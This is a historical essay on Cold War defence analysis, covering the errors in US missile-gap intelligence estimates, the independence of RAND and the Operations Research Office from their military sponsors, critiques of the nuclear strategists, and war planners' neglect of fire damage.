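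Other evidence supports most of this, but not every detail. The American Prospect (1994) also describes an estimate from late 1961 that showed four Soviet ICBMs. The September estimate gave 10 to 25 launchers, so Ellsberg either saw a later revision or remembered the number analysts eventually settled on. Satellite photographs were indeed among the government's most closely guarded material, but RAND was not completely cut off. Arthur Raymond, the former Douglas engineer who was by then a RAND vice president, sat on the Hyland panel, which arrived at no more than 25 launchers. After Alsop's column of 25 September, any strategist could read the main point in a newspaper.

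Ellsberg's story is therefore good evidence that secrecy slowed the correction at RAND, but not that his colleagues refused to believe the low figure, because in this account he did not tell them about it. Raymond's place on the panel and Alsop's column do not show how quickly RAND's strategists changed their calculations.

### How much did interests explain?

The Air Force's interest in buying missiles may better explain why its forecasts were higher than the CIA's than why both were too high. In August 1960 the Air Force forecast 200 Soviet launchers for mid-1961, which was 196 too many. The CIA, which had no missiles to buy, was 146 too high, so whatever misled the CIA could account for about three quarters of the Air Force's error. For mid-1963 the Air Force was 609 too high and the CIA 309, about half as much. The agencies had less evidence about 1963, and that forecast also mattered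 more for the weapons the services wanted to buy.

The CIA's own interests conflicted. Kaplan notes that its analysts were eager to break into military estimates, and could do so by proving the Air Force wrong. Dulles, however, was reluctant to disown forecasts that his agency had supported for years. Financial interest alone does not explain what the industry advisers did. Hyland's 1959 panel included engineers from missile and electronics companies and the officers in charge of American missile programmes, all of whom could have gained from an alarming report. Instead, they lowered the estimated pace of the Soviet build-up, although not nearly enough.

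Caution explains more of the common error. Estimators who understated the threat might leave the country open to attack, while those who overstated it would waste money. They also had to produce a number. In a February 1961 note later found in CIA files, Sherman Kent, who ran the office that drafted the estimates, wrote that the evidence on production and deployment was so poor that he would rather have given no figures. But the threat was too important to leave them out, and defence planners needed something to plan against. A written range such as 140 to 200 looked far more certain than the estimators were.

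Soviet boasting made the high numbers easier to believe, though it probably did more to sustain the error than to start it. In February 1959 Khrushchev announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and a CIA paper that June treated this as fact. A year later, in another estimate the State Department has published, analysts still thought the increased rate of testing made his claim more credible. But they had arrived at the figure of 500 more than a year before the speech, and Soviet secrecy kept them from checking it.

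British intelligence, working from much the same evidence, made lower and more accurate forecasts of Soviet ICBMs. Its analysts started from different assumptions, so a forecast of hundreds of missiles did not follow from the evidence alone. But the British did poorly on medium-range missiles, so they were not simply better forecasters.

According to the CIA's *Part II Soviet Strategic Force Development from Intentions and Capabilities*, later American forecasts of the number of Soviet ICBM launchers were too low by about as much as earlier ones had been too high. The Air Force wanted a large budget in both periods, so its interest in exaggeration cannot by itself explain errors in both directions. Embarrassment over the missile gap may have made analysts too cautious about high numbers.

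### The Army's and Navy's lower figures

The Army and Navy came closest to the truth, but they had an obvious reason to prefer a low number. The Navy also had a long record of doubting Soviet abilities. Kaplan describes a senior naval intelligence official who had worked on the American bomb and refused for years to believe that the Soviet Union had built one. The Navy's estimate of Soviet bomb material was about a fifth of everyone else's. Because the Navy tended to guess low, its accuracy on missiles doesn't show that its analysis was better.

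Yet the two services had the same interests in 1957 as in 1960, and in 1957 they accepted the number 500. As late as February 1960 they forecast at least 140 launchers for mid-1961. They reduced this to about 50 after the spring search found nothing outside the test range. Their interests may have made them quicker to accept that result, but the timing suggests they were also responding to it.

The Army gave a reason that others could check. In a footnote to the August 1960 estimate, as the State Department printed it, the Army's intelligence chief objected that much of the evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient led to "unrealistic over-estimation". Suppose the Soviet Union had 30 launch sites scattered at random, and American photographs covered a tenth of the places where they might be. The chance of missing all 30 would be 0.9 to the 30th power, or about 4 percent.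 If there were only one site, the chance of missing it would be 90 percent. Finding nothing was therefore a good reason to doubt a large force, even with poor coverage.

The Air Force could have replied that the Soviet Union would not scatter its sites at random if it knew where the U-2s had flown, and that an analyst might not recognise a launcher that looked nothing like the ones on the test range. This objection was fair in the spring of 1960, but it became weaker with each satellite mission. The Air Force was still dissenting in September 1961. By then, its interest in a high figure seems to explain the dissent better than its doubts about the photographs do.

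The Army and Navy were also wrong by a wide margin. They estimated 50 launchers for mid-1961, more than twelve times the true number, and 200 for mid-1963, more than double the true number for that date. They showed somewhat better judgment on one important point, how to treat a search that found nothing. According to Kaplan, few people in the CIA or the Air Force took their figures seriously at the time, partly because the two services so obviously stood to gain if the figures were right.

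## What happened when an organisation displeased its sponsor?

Daniel Ellsberg kept quiet about the corrected missile estimate without being threatened, because he could guess what would happen if he talked. The managers of advisory organisations had to make similar judgments about their contracts, and they could learn from what happened to organisations that gave offence. RAND gave offence three times between 1958 and 1962 and kept its Air Force contract each time. The Army's Operations Research Office (ORO) also quarrelled with its sponsor and did not survive.

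### A book about surrender

In 1958 Stanford University Press published *Strategic Surrender*, a study of how wars end. Paul Kecskemeti, of RAND's social science division, had begun it as a part-time project, with public money, while Truman was president. Most of the book is about the surrenders of France, Italy, Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

Kecskemeti argued that surrender is a bargain in which the loser gives up its remaining fighting power and the winner avoids the last battles. After Hitler's death, for example, the German government went on fighting the Russians while its troops readily surrendered to the British and Americans, and between two and three million Germans escaped to the west. He thought a rigid demand for unconditional surrender made such bargains harder and might leave nobody in the enemy country with the authority to surrender.

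Only thirteen pages of Kecskemeti's book *Strategic Surrender* dealt with the future, according to Amrine's (1958) review of the same title in *Air Force* magazine. In those pages Kecskemeti considered whether a country might one day destroy an enemy's forces so completely in a first strike that the enemy would give up without fighting. He did not name the United States or the Soviet Union there, but RAND had been warning for years that a surprise attack could destroy most of SAC, and readers could easily think of the two countries themselves.

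On 8 August 1958 Thomas Phillips, a retired Army general who wrote about military affairs for the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, reported that three nonprofit agencies were studying whether the United States could fight on after a nuclear attack, and that one of them was studying when it would be advisable to surrender. Stuart Symington, a senator campaigning on the missile gap, put the article in the Congressional Record to show that American defences were weak. He had little interest in surrender itself. President Eisenhower was reportedly furious, and top Pentagon officials were said to have spent two hours doing nothing but looking for Phillips's sources.

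Richard Russell, a Democratic senator from Georgia, then proposed an amendment to a spending bill. It barred the government from paying any person or company to study "when and how or in what circumstances" the United States should surrender, and cut off the salary of any official who proposed or commissioned such a study. Another senator, Styles Bridges, wanted the government to dismiss anyone who took part in one, and called such work a typical Communist technique.

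Several senators thought the amendment was unnecessary, and Time called the matter the "year's silliest issue". American Diplomacy's *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (2004) recounts that Leverett Saltonstall tried to explain what the book was about, and that John Sherman Cooper objected to the suggestion that American officials might be planning to surrender. But senators feared that a vote against the amendment would look like a vote for surrender. It passed by 88 to 2, and became law after the House accepted it.

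RAND defended itself cautiously, stating publicly that the book did not deal with "any hypothetical US surrender" and discussed negotiation only in wars that the United States was winning. This was a fair description of most of the book, but it played down what the last pages implied. Kecskemeti had written that full-scale nuclear war could leave a loser with no working society to hand over, and Phillips pointed out that this applied to the United States as much as to anyone else. RAND could have answered that a government ought to know how a nuclear war might end, including one that was going badly, but in August 1958 it was safer to deny that the book dealt with US surrender.

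RAND seems to have taken much of the blame for another organisation's work. In *More About Strategic Surrender*, a letter to *Air Force* magazine that autumn, Phillips explained that his three agencies were RAND, ORO and one he would not name. According to a senator quoted in the press, a Defense Department official had admitted that a study of all-out war covered the conditions under which either side might be forced to surrender. Phillips identified this as the unnamed agency's study. The magazine's editors had earlier denied that it existed but now accepted that he was right. *American Diplomacy* still treats the story of a surrender study as imaginary, which is correct for Kecskemeti's book but probably not for the other project.

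Congress, which supplied the money that every service passed on to its analysts, took offence, but the Air Force had not complained. The Air Force's supporters' magazine recommended the book in October, and Phillips wrote that a senior Air Force general had first drawn his attention to the studies. The general argued that if the Soviet Union destroyed three quarters of SAC in a surprise attack, the United States would afterwards lose ten cities for every Soviet one, which made a good case for spending more on SAC.

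It is hard to tell whether the ban changed what anyone studied. According to American Diplomacy, the law had no consequences. But it was vague enough to worry a manager, Cooper, who asked whether it would apply to a case like the surrender of Corregidor, the island fortress that American troops gave up to Japan in 1942. After August 1958, anyone at RAND who wanted to study how to end a losing nuclear war had a new reason to choose a less conspicuous title or another subject. The best evidence of self-censorship would be a proposal that somebody withdrew or renamed after the vote.

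### The study of offensive forces

RAND also had trouble with the Air Force itself in 1958. David Jardini, who wrote a history of RAND's move into social research, calls RAND's study of offensive forces that year a watershed in relations between the two.

The subject helps to explain why. In its studies of bomber bases, RAND had avoided the question of how many aircraft the Air Force needed, but that question is hard to avoid in a study of the whole offensive force. Such a study has to compare bombers with missiles and old aircraft with new ones, so some programme that officers care about is likely to do badly. In 1959, for example, Wohlstetter and Rowen advised retiring the B-47s early.

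Paxson had caused similar offence in 1950, when his cheap turboprop threatened the B-52. By 1958 RAND was much better known, so an unwelcome comparison could do more harm to a programme if it reached the Secretary of Defense or Congress. That may be why officers who had put up with Paxson's study as an interesting failure were less tolerant of this one.

The Air Force kept the contract, and two years later it was still paying for nearly everything at RAND. A turning point of this kind is a loss of trust, and its effects are harder to trace than those of a cancelled contract.

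Hounshell, who drew on Jardini's research, emphasises RAND's work for the Office of the Secretary of Defense (OSD) as the cause of its estrangement from the Air Force. But if relations were already deteriorating in 1958, that work cannot have been the only cause. OSD may have given RAND's analysts another audience for conclusions that the Air Force was already reluctant to hear.

### The standoff of 1962

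After 1961, when several of RAND's economists had moved into McNamara's Pentagon, OSD began to fund a growing amount of research at RAND, and the results often conflicted with the Air Force's views. The Air Force had some reason to feel wronged. For fifteen years it had paid RAND's staff, shown them its plans and given them its data, and now the officials who cut its budget could hire the same people. Collbohm had also once promised that RAND would raise unwelcome findings "within the family", which had not included OSD.

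In late 1961 Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force, tried to regain control of RAND with a policy that it should coordinate with the Air Force before working for anyone else. Congress was also pressing the Air Force to spend less on consultants, and Hounshell thinks Zuckert was sincerely trying to comply. Zuckert may have wanted both to save money and to control RAND. The restrictions do not show which mattered more to him, because they would have served either purpose.

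Collbohm refused to negotiate. He told Zuckert that the only alternative to giving RAND what it wanted was to close it immediately. Zuckert sent his deputy, Max Golden, to find a compromise. Golden reported on 28 April 1962 that he had listened to Collbohm for more than an hour and that Collbohm's dedication had "overwhelmed" him. He added that the Air Force did not have RAND's "callous luxury of jeopardizing the national interest". He had therefore accepted the old terms "with a gun at our head".

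Golden was explaining to his superior why he had come back with nothing, so he had a reason to make Collbohm sound unreasonable, but not to pretend that the Air Force had lost. His memorandum is therefore better evidence of RAND's strength than anything RAND's managers later said about their independence.

Collbohm may have been bluffing. If he had closed RAND, he would have lost his job and destroyed an organisation he had spent sixteen years building. But Zuckert did not need to be sure that he meant it. If losing RAND would have been ten times as bad for the Air Force as accepting the old terms, it made sense to give way if there was more than one chance in ten that Collbohm would carry out his threat. And if RAND had closed, many of its analysts could have found work at universities or with McNamara, so the Air Force might still have had to deal with them, as full-time employees of OSD.

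Zuckert was also weak inside the Pentagon. In 1948 people had called Symington, then Secretary of the Air Force, the third most powerful man in the world. Zuckert admitted that he was little more than a group vice president (Watson, 1993, *The Office of the Secretary of the Air Force, 1947-1965*), and he had to make an appointment to talk to the Under Secretary of Defense. A 1958 law had put the service secretaries more firmly under the Secretary of Defense, and any assistant secretary of defense, including Charles Hitch, formerly of RAND, could now give them orders.

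McNamara had also signed the Bell report, which the Bureau of the Budget delivered on 30 April, two days after Golden wrote his memorandum. The report favoured letting organisations like RAND work for several clients. If Zuckert had let RAND close, he would have had to defend the decision to a superior who used its methods, employed its former staff and had just endorsed the opposite policy.

### The end of the Operations Research Office

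Ellis Johnson, a physicist who had worked on naval mines during the war, ran ORO from its foundation in 1948 and liked to take risks. New employees often waited six months to a year for a security clearance, so he let some of them see highly classified material at his own discretion. The Army commended him for this in March 1950. During the Korean War he sent eight teams to the Far East, and more than half of his staff eventually served in combat zones.

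The Army could accept a controversial finding from ORO. It asked the office to study whether Black soldiers should join units that had been all white, and the analysts strongly favoured integration. Some Army leaders may have wanted that answer, since the Army had asked the question, but the subject was very sensitive and ORO kept its contract for another decade.

Johnson caused more offence through publicity. He started a summer programme in which high-school students worked on military problems, some of them secret, including the likely effects of an atomic attack on the capital. The *Washington Post* reported the results under the headline "A-Attack to Kill 80%, 11 Boy Scientists Predict". ORO's civil defence study was also one of the three behind Phillips's story of August 1958. Johnson had used the study in testimony to a House subcommittee, estimating that a nuclear attack might kill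 15 million to 90 million Americans.

The Army was developing a defence against missiles and could have used these numbers to ask for more money, but it seems to have objected to losing control of what the public heard. It also disliked the range of the office's work, which Johnson had extended into non-military subjects.

The Army first narrowed the kinds of problem that ORO could study, according to a biography of Johnson published by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research. It then let its contract with Johns Hopkins University expire, and Johnson resigned. The historian Charles Shrader describes the contract's end as a cancellation, in August 1961. In a passage that The Dupuy Institute's *Historians and the Early Era of U.S. Army Operations Research* (2019) quotes, he attributes it to the Army's distrust of analysts, doubts about whether the studies were timely and relevant,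 ORO's expanding interests and, above all, Johnson's "irascible personality".

The Army's next steps support the explanation that Johnson's personality was the problem, though that explanation is also convenient because it spares both the Army and the rest of the staff from blame. The Army got rid of Johnson and his university but continued much of the work. A new nonprofit, the Research Analysis Corporation (RAC), took over ORO's offices, its research programme and most of its people. The Army would hardly have kept so many of the analysts if it had wanted to punish them for their conclusions.

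Those who stayed lost some of their freedom, either immediately or later. INFORMS's *Operations Research Office/RAC* reports that the Army would not allow RAC to work on fundamental, long-range problems. This made it harder for RAC to win large projects and pay its staff, and in 1972 its trustees sold its assets and contracts to a commercial firm. The Army set up its own analysis agency.

The quality of the Army's evidence also suffered. ORO had collected data in the field, and historians, lawyers and social scientists made up about two fifths of its staff. RAC moved towards computer models and war games. By the early 1970s analysts elsewhere, including Martin Shubik and Garry Brewer of RAND, were complaining that the Army's combat simulations did not rest on real data. The Dupuy Institute gives several causes for the shift, including the Vietnam War and changing fashions in management, so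 the break with Johnson can only partly explain it.

### What made RAND hard to punish

RAND and ORO each depended on one service, and each annoyed it. An important difference between them was their contracts. The Air Force paid RAND for a research programme that lasted several years. Frank Stanton, who chaired RAND's trustees from 1961 to 1967, told an interviewer for Columbia University Libraries that the military gave RAND a budget and RAND decided how to spend it for the future benefit of the Air Force.

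Under this arrangement the Air Force did not buy each study separately, so an officer who disliked one could not quietly decline to buy the next. He had to persuade RAND's managers to change their programme, or persuade his own superiors to challenge the whole contract, including the parts that other officers valued.

RAND also had a little money of its own. Elsewhere in the Columbia University Libraries interview, Stanton called it "side pocket money" and said it paid for work that RAND thought necessary but the Air Force did not necessarily want. He recalled that the Air Force was often delighted with the results. He also said RAND generally discussed proposed studies with the Air Force first, so officers usually had a chance to object before a study began.

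Working capital mattered most if a client left. If an organisation costs $10 million a year to run and has saved $10 million, it can pay its staff for a year after losing its only client while it looks for another. If a second client already pays half the bills, the same savings last two years. Without savings, the organisation may have to close before anyone can negotiate. Keeping a year's costs in the bank, as Stanton wished to do, was therefore insurance against the threat that Zuckert might have made.

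The Ford Foundation's loan had helped RAND put up its own building in Santa Monica, which Hounshell thinks gave the young organisation solidity and permanence. Other research centres could not be sure what they would keep after a break with their sponsor. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the government had no general rule about who owned a centre's assets or what should happen to them if it closed, and decided case by case. ORO's facilities and staff went to its successor.

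RAND's reputation made closing it difficult. The Atlantic's *The Rand Corporation and Our Policy Makers* (1963) described it as the country's "single most influential research organization". An Air Force secretary who closed it would have had to explain himself to Congress, the newspapers and McNamara. Its reputation also helped the staff find other jobs, which made Collbohm's threat easier to believe. Johnson was well known too, but his publicity came from stories that embarrassed his sponsor.

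RAND did not hold all these advantages throughout the period. In 1950 it had the contract and the loan but no second client and only a short record, and it softened its advice after officers rejected Paxson's bomber. In 1962, by contrast, Collbohm threatened to close RAND, perhaps partly because he cared more about its right to manage itself than about any one aircraft.

### The price of independence

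The Air Force gave way in 1962, but it could still make itself less dependent on RAND. It had already done so in the 1950s, without any quarrel, when RAND's part in the missile programme shrank as the Air Force acquired more expertise of its own and hired Ramo-Wooldridge. After the dispute over OSD, it built up its own systems analysis offices, largely independent of RAND. These made it easier to do without RAND in any future dispute.

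In the interview for Columbia University Libraries, Stanton said he wanted at least half of RAND's income to come from non-military work. He also hoped to apply its skills to civilian problems. RAND decided in 1965 to diversify into domestic research, though Hounshell dates the decision to 1966. Money was one motive, but not necessarily the only one. Stanton talked about the abilities of RAND's analysts with obvious pride, and he seems to have believed they could do useful work on housing, justice and health care.

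Collbohm was the wrong president for this plan because he had long believed that RAND should have one client. Time estimated in 1966 that he had put 95 percent of its effort into purely military research. The magazine reported that he would retire at the end of the year, but according to Jardini, RAND had asked him to resign. Both accounts can be true, since both sides would have preferred to announce a retirement, but Collbohm was only 59. He lost his post partly because RAND no longer wanted to depend on the Air Force, which he had defeated in 1962.

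His successor was Henry Rowen, who had worked on the basing study with Wohlstetter and had then spent more than five years in Washington, at OSD and the Bureau of the Budget. He knew the new clients well, but soon found that civilian sponsors could also turn RAND down. He believed he had arranged for RAND to run the Urban Institute, a research centre on city problems that the government planned to model on RAND. Joseph Califano, President Johnson's chief adviser on domestic policy, and his staff blocked this.

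Rowen had more success in New York, where the city and RAND founded a joint institute in 1968. RAND's spending on domestic research caught up with its spending on national security research in the late 1970s. It fell behind again in the 1980s, when President Reagan increased the defence budget and military work rose to about 80 percent of RAND's total. Even after RAND had many possible clients, its research programme depended on what funding was available.

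### When was a threat credible?

A sponsor could credibly threaten to drop an organisation if it could keep the staff it valued. The Army could keep most of ORO's staff because Johns Hopkins held the contract and they were willing to work for another employer. The Air Force had no obvious way to keep RAND's analysts if Collbohm closed the corporation, and OSD was ready to employ some of them.

The sponsor also needed support from above, or at least no opposition. Zuckert had neither McNamara's backing nor much power of his own. Congress had no such difficulty with the surrender ban. Senators could vote for it without political risk, while a vote against it might be hard to explain at the next election. Congress was therefore a more dangerous opponent for RAND than the Air Force, although it took little notice of individual studies.

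Small penalties were often more credible threats than large ones. Ending RAND's contract would have hurt the Air Force badly, but the Air Force lost very little by refusing an analyst access to secret intelligence, and it could always give security as the reason. It could also delay data, stop inviting someone to briefings, or give an interesting problem to another organisation. An analyst who had watched Collbohm win in 1962 could be confident that RAND would survive a quarrel with the Air Force but unsure whether his own project would.

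RAND's independence as a corporation also did not protect its employees' jobs, because RAND itself could force them out, as it did Wohlstetter in 1963. Losing the job would have been a greater threat to a less famous analyst whose best work was secret.

A second client reduced the first one's power but made demands of its own. In the early 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission was the main funder of RAND's nuclear physics department. Its security rules gradually cut the physicists off from their colleagues, although RAND was meant to bring different specialists together. OSD wanted studies that would help it compare the services' weapons and control their budgets. RAND's economists already believed in that work, so they hardly needed to change their views to please McNamara. But an analyst who thought the economists' methods left out something important now had two clients who might not want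 to hear it, for different reasons.

New York's mayor, John Lindsay, promoted the 1968 institute as a way to give the city's agencies the modern management thinking that McNamara had used in the Pentagon. He chose the method before RAND's analysts had studied the city's problems.

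## What did the analysis leave out, and was money the reason?

The best-known critics of the nuclear strategists accepted much of their calculations. They complained more about what the strategists had left out, such as how American forces looked from Moscow, whether it could be right to plan the deaths of millions, and whether disarmament might be safer than deterrence.

Funding is harder to blame for a missing question than for a wrong answer, because people leave no record of questions that didn't occur to them and every study has to omit nearly everything. Funding becomes a plausible explanation if the question could have harmed the sponsor's interests and people with other sources of income were asking it, but it is less plausible if the sponsor's rivals also missed the question.

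In 1949 the Navy criticised the Air Force's bombers before Congress, arguing that they would not get through Soviet defences and would do little harm if they did. The Navy seems not to have argued that Soviet bombs could destroy the bombers on the ground, although that would have been a much stronger argument. RAND made that argument a few years later, in work funded by the Air Force.

### Blackett on numbers and threats

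Patrick Blackett was a British physicist who won a Nobel Prize and helped found operations research. During the war, he found from shipping records that convoys of more than 40 ships had lost about 1.1 percent of their ships, while smaller convoys had lost about 2.5 percent. The Admiralty could save ships by sailing larger convoys, and it could check his conclusion against later sinkings.

Nuclear strategists had no data comparable to the wartime counts of sinkings. Blackett warned that the answers from an abstract model of war depend on its assumptions, so an exact-looking figure might be little more than a guess. He also thought that the strategists inflated the threat by judging the Soviet Union by what its forces could do, while expecting Soviet planners to judge the United States by its peaceful intentions. He called it absurd to expect an enemy to rely on "our own estimate of our moral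 character." The scientist Solly Zuckerman quoted this argument from Blackett's *Studies of War* (1962) in a 1985 exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books.

A Soviet planner in 1961 who looked only at capabilities would have seen four Soviet missile launchers facing well over a thousand American bombers, and could reasonably have feared a first strike. The American strategists Wohlstetter and Rowen had admitted that their policy carried this risk, but they studied it far less carefully than they studied Soviet attacks.

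Wohlstetter had started the argument in "The Delicate Balance of Terror" by naming Blackett among the eminent people who thought that deterrence was more or less automatic. Blackett answered in the April 1961 issue of *Encounter*, a British monthly. The Spectator's *Trigger Fingers* (1961) welcomed his article and said that the deterrents on both sides "really deter". Later that year the missile gap disappeared, which supported Blackett's view that the strategists had exaggerated the threat.

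Wohlstetter replied in 1964 and again in the letters of 1985. He wrote in The New York Review of Books that Blackett had known nothing of the basing study or its successor, because both were top secret. The analysts had spent years on details such as radar cover and fuel, and Air Force officers had checked their work for months. He also accused Blackett of changing sides. In 1948 Blackett had thought that a determined people could learn to withstand atomic bombs, but by 1961 he was relying on the threat of bombing Soviet cities. (Blackett could have pointed out that the hydrogen bomb had arrived in between.)

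Citing secret work was a fair way to defend it, but it also meant that no outsider could have won the argument at the time. Outsiders could also miss work that was not secret. According to Wohlstetter, the basing study had been open since 1962, but Zuckerman, who had advised the British government on nuclear policy for years, first heard of it in 1985.

In *Theory and Opposed-Systems Design*, Wohlstetter (1968) gave a better answer to the charge of false precision, advising analysts to build their models to favour the option they expected to reject. The basing study had done this by giving the overseas bombers better defences than the Air Force planned. If an option loses even with such help, the choice does not depend on the exact numbers. This is a good way to choose between two means of doing the same job, but it cannot show how likely a Soviet attack is, which was the subject of Blackett's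 complaint about intentions.

### Rapoport on conscience

Anatol Rapoport was a mathematical biologist at the University of Michigan and an expert on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books could hardly imagine a gentler introduction to the subject than Rapoport's. He disliked the strategists' methods even though he understood them well.

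In *Strategy and Conscience* (1964), Anatol Rapoport argued that strategic thinking trains people to see an opponent only as an obstacle and to take their own side's aims as given. He thought someone guided by conscience would start by questioning those aims. He often used a game called the prisoner's dilemma to show what pure calculation can miss.

In a hypothetical game, two countries must each decide whether to arm. If neither arms, each gets a benefit of 3, and if both arm, each gets 1. If only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each country does better by arming, since 4 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. Two governments that calculate correctly therefore end up with 1 each, when they could have had 3. Rapoport thought they could get the 3 only by asking what both of them ought to do. A strategist could answer that the 0 might stand for conquest, and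 that a government has no right to risk conquest in the hope that the other country won't arm.

RAND's staff seldom raised such questions in writing. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of RAND's political war games, describes moral language as almost excluded from the early strategists' discussions. But moral judgments came up anyway when members of the social science division played out Cold War crises together in the mid-1950s. Many of RAND's staff had fled the Second World War or lived through its horrors. They seem to have had moral concerns but no accepted way of putting them into a report.

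Some strategists conceded part of the case. The reviewer William Lee Miller had called Herman Kahn's book *On Thermonuclear War* amoral, though not immoral. In a letter with the same title, Kahn wrote that he was "very sympathetic" to Miller's main argument, and agreed that game theory could contribute only a little. Wohlstetter said that studies like his had made "little or no use" of game theory.

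That was true of the basing study but not of everything RAND did. Hounshell lists game theory among the important tools that RAND developed. In the RAND paper *Games and Simulations*, Dalkey (1964) recalled widespread early attempts to apply it to military problems. In any case, the denial answered only part of Rapoport's objection, because an analyst can take a government's aims for granted without using game theory.

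Bernard Brodie was less conciliatory, complaining in a 1964 article of intellectuals who looked down on mathematical strategy while enjoying the security it gave them. One writer he had used as an example protested in a letter, *Morals and Strategy*, that he had no distaste for RAND and wanted the government to have expert advisers. Brodie also assumed that mathematical strategy had made the country safer, which critics like Rapoport doubted.

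### Green on hidden politics

The political scientist Philip Green argued, at length in *Deadly Logic* (1966) and more briefly in the magazine *Dissent*, that the strategists presented political choices as science. In *Social Scientists and Nuclear Deterrence*, he pointed out that deterrence works only if most leaders of every nuclear power are rational and well informed most of the time, in exactly the way the theory requires. Nobody had shown that they were. He also thought that choosing deterrence over disarmament depended on what kind of world one wanted, which no calculation could settle.

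His sharpest criticism was of Kahn's work on civil defence, which drew on a 1958 RAND study. Kahn's estimates of the deaths from a "likely" attack ranged from 2 million to 90 million, and he didn't say why a reader should believe any particular figure. Kahn had also admitted that he and his colleagues "did not look at the interaction among the effects we did study." Such interactions could matter a great deal, because people who could survive either a dose of radiation or a lack of food and medical care might die from the two together.

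Green was also unconvinced by Thomas Schelling's experiments. Schelling asked pairs of people to divide $100 into two shares without talking to each other. They got the money only if their divisions matched, which often happened because an even split was the obvious choice. Schelling suggested that enemies in a war might settle on obvious limits in the same way, for example by not using nuclear weapons. Green objected that Schelling's volunteers shared a culture and had no quarrel. The psychologist Morton Deutsch had made his volunteers somewhat hostile to one another, and his results were evidence against Schelling's suggestion.

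Green thought that personal rewards partly explained these faults. Experts had "both more prestige and higher salaries" than amateurs, so clever people had a motive to claim a science where none existed. This charge differs from the one that analysts pleased the Air Force, and it applies just as well to universities. Several of the writers he criticised were professors, such as Oskar Morgenstern and Klaus Knorr of Princeton.

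Wohlstetter answered the complaint that strategists accepted their government's aims by saying that good analysts always treated aims as provisional. A government has many conflicting goals, and a study may show that the government is sacrificing one important goal for another. He thought that questioning goals was not very dangerous in Washington, because there were always enough factions to give a critic some protection. He made fun of the idea that the method belonged to the "power structure" and said that a revolutionary could use it too.

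He had a point, since the strategists did question some aims. The basing study replaced the aim of having bombers near their targets with that of having bombers left after an attack. Wohlstetter also mentioned studies of how to inspect for violations of a ban on underground nuclear tests. But the strategists were choosing among goals that some faction in Washington already held. They gave little attention to complete disarmament, which had little support there.

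### Brodie's criticism from inside

Brodie made his main attack on the economists who had come to dominate strategy after he left RAND in 1966, in a 1971 article and in *War and Politics* (1973). He argued that they were good at comparing weapons but knew too little history and politics, and that this had contributed to the failure in Vietnam. He had also come to doubt that the Soviet Union would attack out of the blue, however exposed the American bombers were, because governments need a political reason to go to war.

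One of Wohlstetter's examples shows what Brodie meant. Wohlstetter calculated that the United States could deliver four times as much to the border of Thailand and Laos from 8,500 miles away as China could from 450 miles away, because the bottlenecks turned out to be local roads and ports. This usefully corrected the common belief that the United States was too far from Asia to fight there effectively. But the United States was already supplying half a million troops in nearby South Vietnam and was still not winning.

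In the same essay, Wohlstetter admitted that his kind of analysis worked best where technology dominated the result, and worst where terrain, morale and training did. He knew of no convincing analysis of a war between large armies. Before the war of June 1967, Egypt had about 430 combat aircraft and Israel about 200, with large gaps in other weapons too. Anyone comparing only these numbers would have wrongly expected Egypt to win.

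This limit of the method makes it harder to blame money for what the analysis left out. Analysts who preferred measurable problems would have studied bombers and missiles much more than guerrilla war, and so would analysts who wanted to please the Air Force. The Army's experience helps to separate the two explanations, because its money did not make ground war easier to calculate. It paid for years of research on the subject, and critics still complained in the 1970s that its combat models did not rest on real data.

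Brodie had personal reasons to criticise the economists, since he had quarrelled with Wohlstetter and watched others get the posts in McNamara's Pentagon. But he had been a historian of naval technology before the atomic bomb and had always taken politics seriously, so his argument did not come only from disappointment. His opponents could have replied that political judgment is even harder to check than a calculation. There was also no way to test Brodie's own belief that small nuclear weapons might be useful on a European battlefield.

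### The fires that war planners did not count

In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), the sociologist Lynn Eden showed that for half a century American war planners calculated the blast damage from nuclear weapons but left out the damage from fire. This omission is easier to judge, because physicists can estimate how much damage fire would do.

A nuclear bomb that explodes in the air releases about half its energy as blast and about a third as heat. The heat sets fire to curtains, paper and other light materials over a wide area within seconds, and the blast starts more fires by breaking stoves and gas pipes. If enough buildings burn at once, the fires merge. The hot air rises and pulls in air from the edges with the force of a gale. This wind feeds the fire and makes it almost impossible to survive inside. This happened at Hiroshima, where about 4.4 square miles burned, roughly the area in which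 blast wrecked ordinary buildings.

Fire becomes more important with larger bombs. The distance at which blast reaches a given strength grows with the cube root of the bomb's energy. Heat spreads out over a sphere, so in perfectly clear air the distance at which it can start fires grows with the square root. The area affected depends on the square of the distance:

- blast area grows in proportion to W^(2/3);
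- fire area grows in proportion to W,

where W is the energy of the bomb. The Hiroshima bomb had the energy of about 15,000 tons of TNT (15 kilotons). With a bomb of 300 kilotons, W is 20 times as large, so the blast area grows about 7.4 times and the fire area up to 20 times. Haze absorbs some of the heat and makes the real difference smaller.

Eden described a 300-kiloton bomb exploding above the Pentagon. She expected fire to cover everything within 3.5 to 4.6 miles, an area of about 40 to 65 square miles. By the usual rules of thumb, blast would wreck buildings within two to three miles, depending on their strength, an area of 13 to 28 square miles. A planner who considered only blast would therefore have predicted 20 to 70 percent of the destruction Eden expected.

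Whether planners counted fire damage affected how many weapons they asked for. Suppose they want to destroy a city of 120 square miles, and ignore overlaps between explosions. They need six bombs if they credit each with 20 square miles of blast damage, but only two if they count fire and credit each with 60 square miles.

Civilian strategists also tended to think in terms of blast. When Wohlstetter estimated how many weapons it would take to kill half the people in a city, he described its shelters by the pressure they could withstand. That measure leaves out fire, which killed many people in Hamburg's shelters in 1943 after they had survived the bombs.

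### Why nobody counted them

Eden traced the omission to the bombing doctrine of the 1930s. American airmen planned to win wars by hitting particular factories and power stations with high explosives. They needed to know how well buildings withstood blast, so they employed structural engineers during and after the war. Fire-protection engineers also worked for them during the war, when American bombers burned Japanese cities, but did not gain a lasting place in the organisation.

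The engineers studied the ruins of Hiroshima and Nagasaki and gave each type of building a number for its resistance to blast. A planner could combine that number with the size of the bomb and the likely aiming error to find the chance of destroying the target. Later tests in the desert produced more data on blast. There was no comparable number for fire, so planners had no way to use predictions about it and there was little demand for research that could have produced them.

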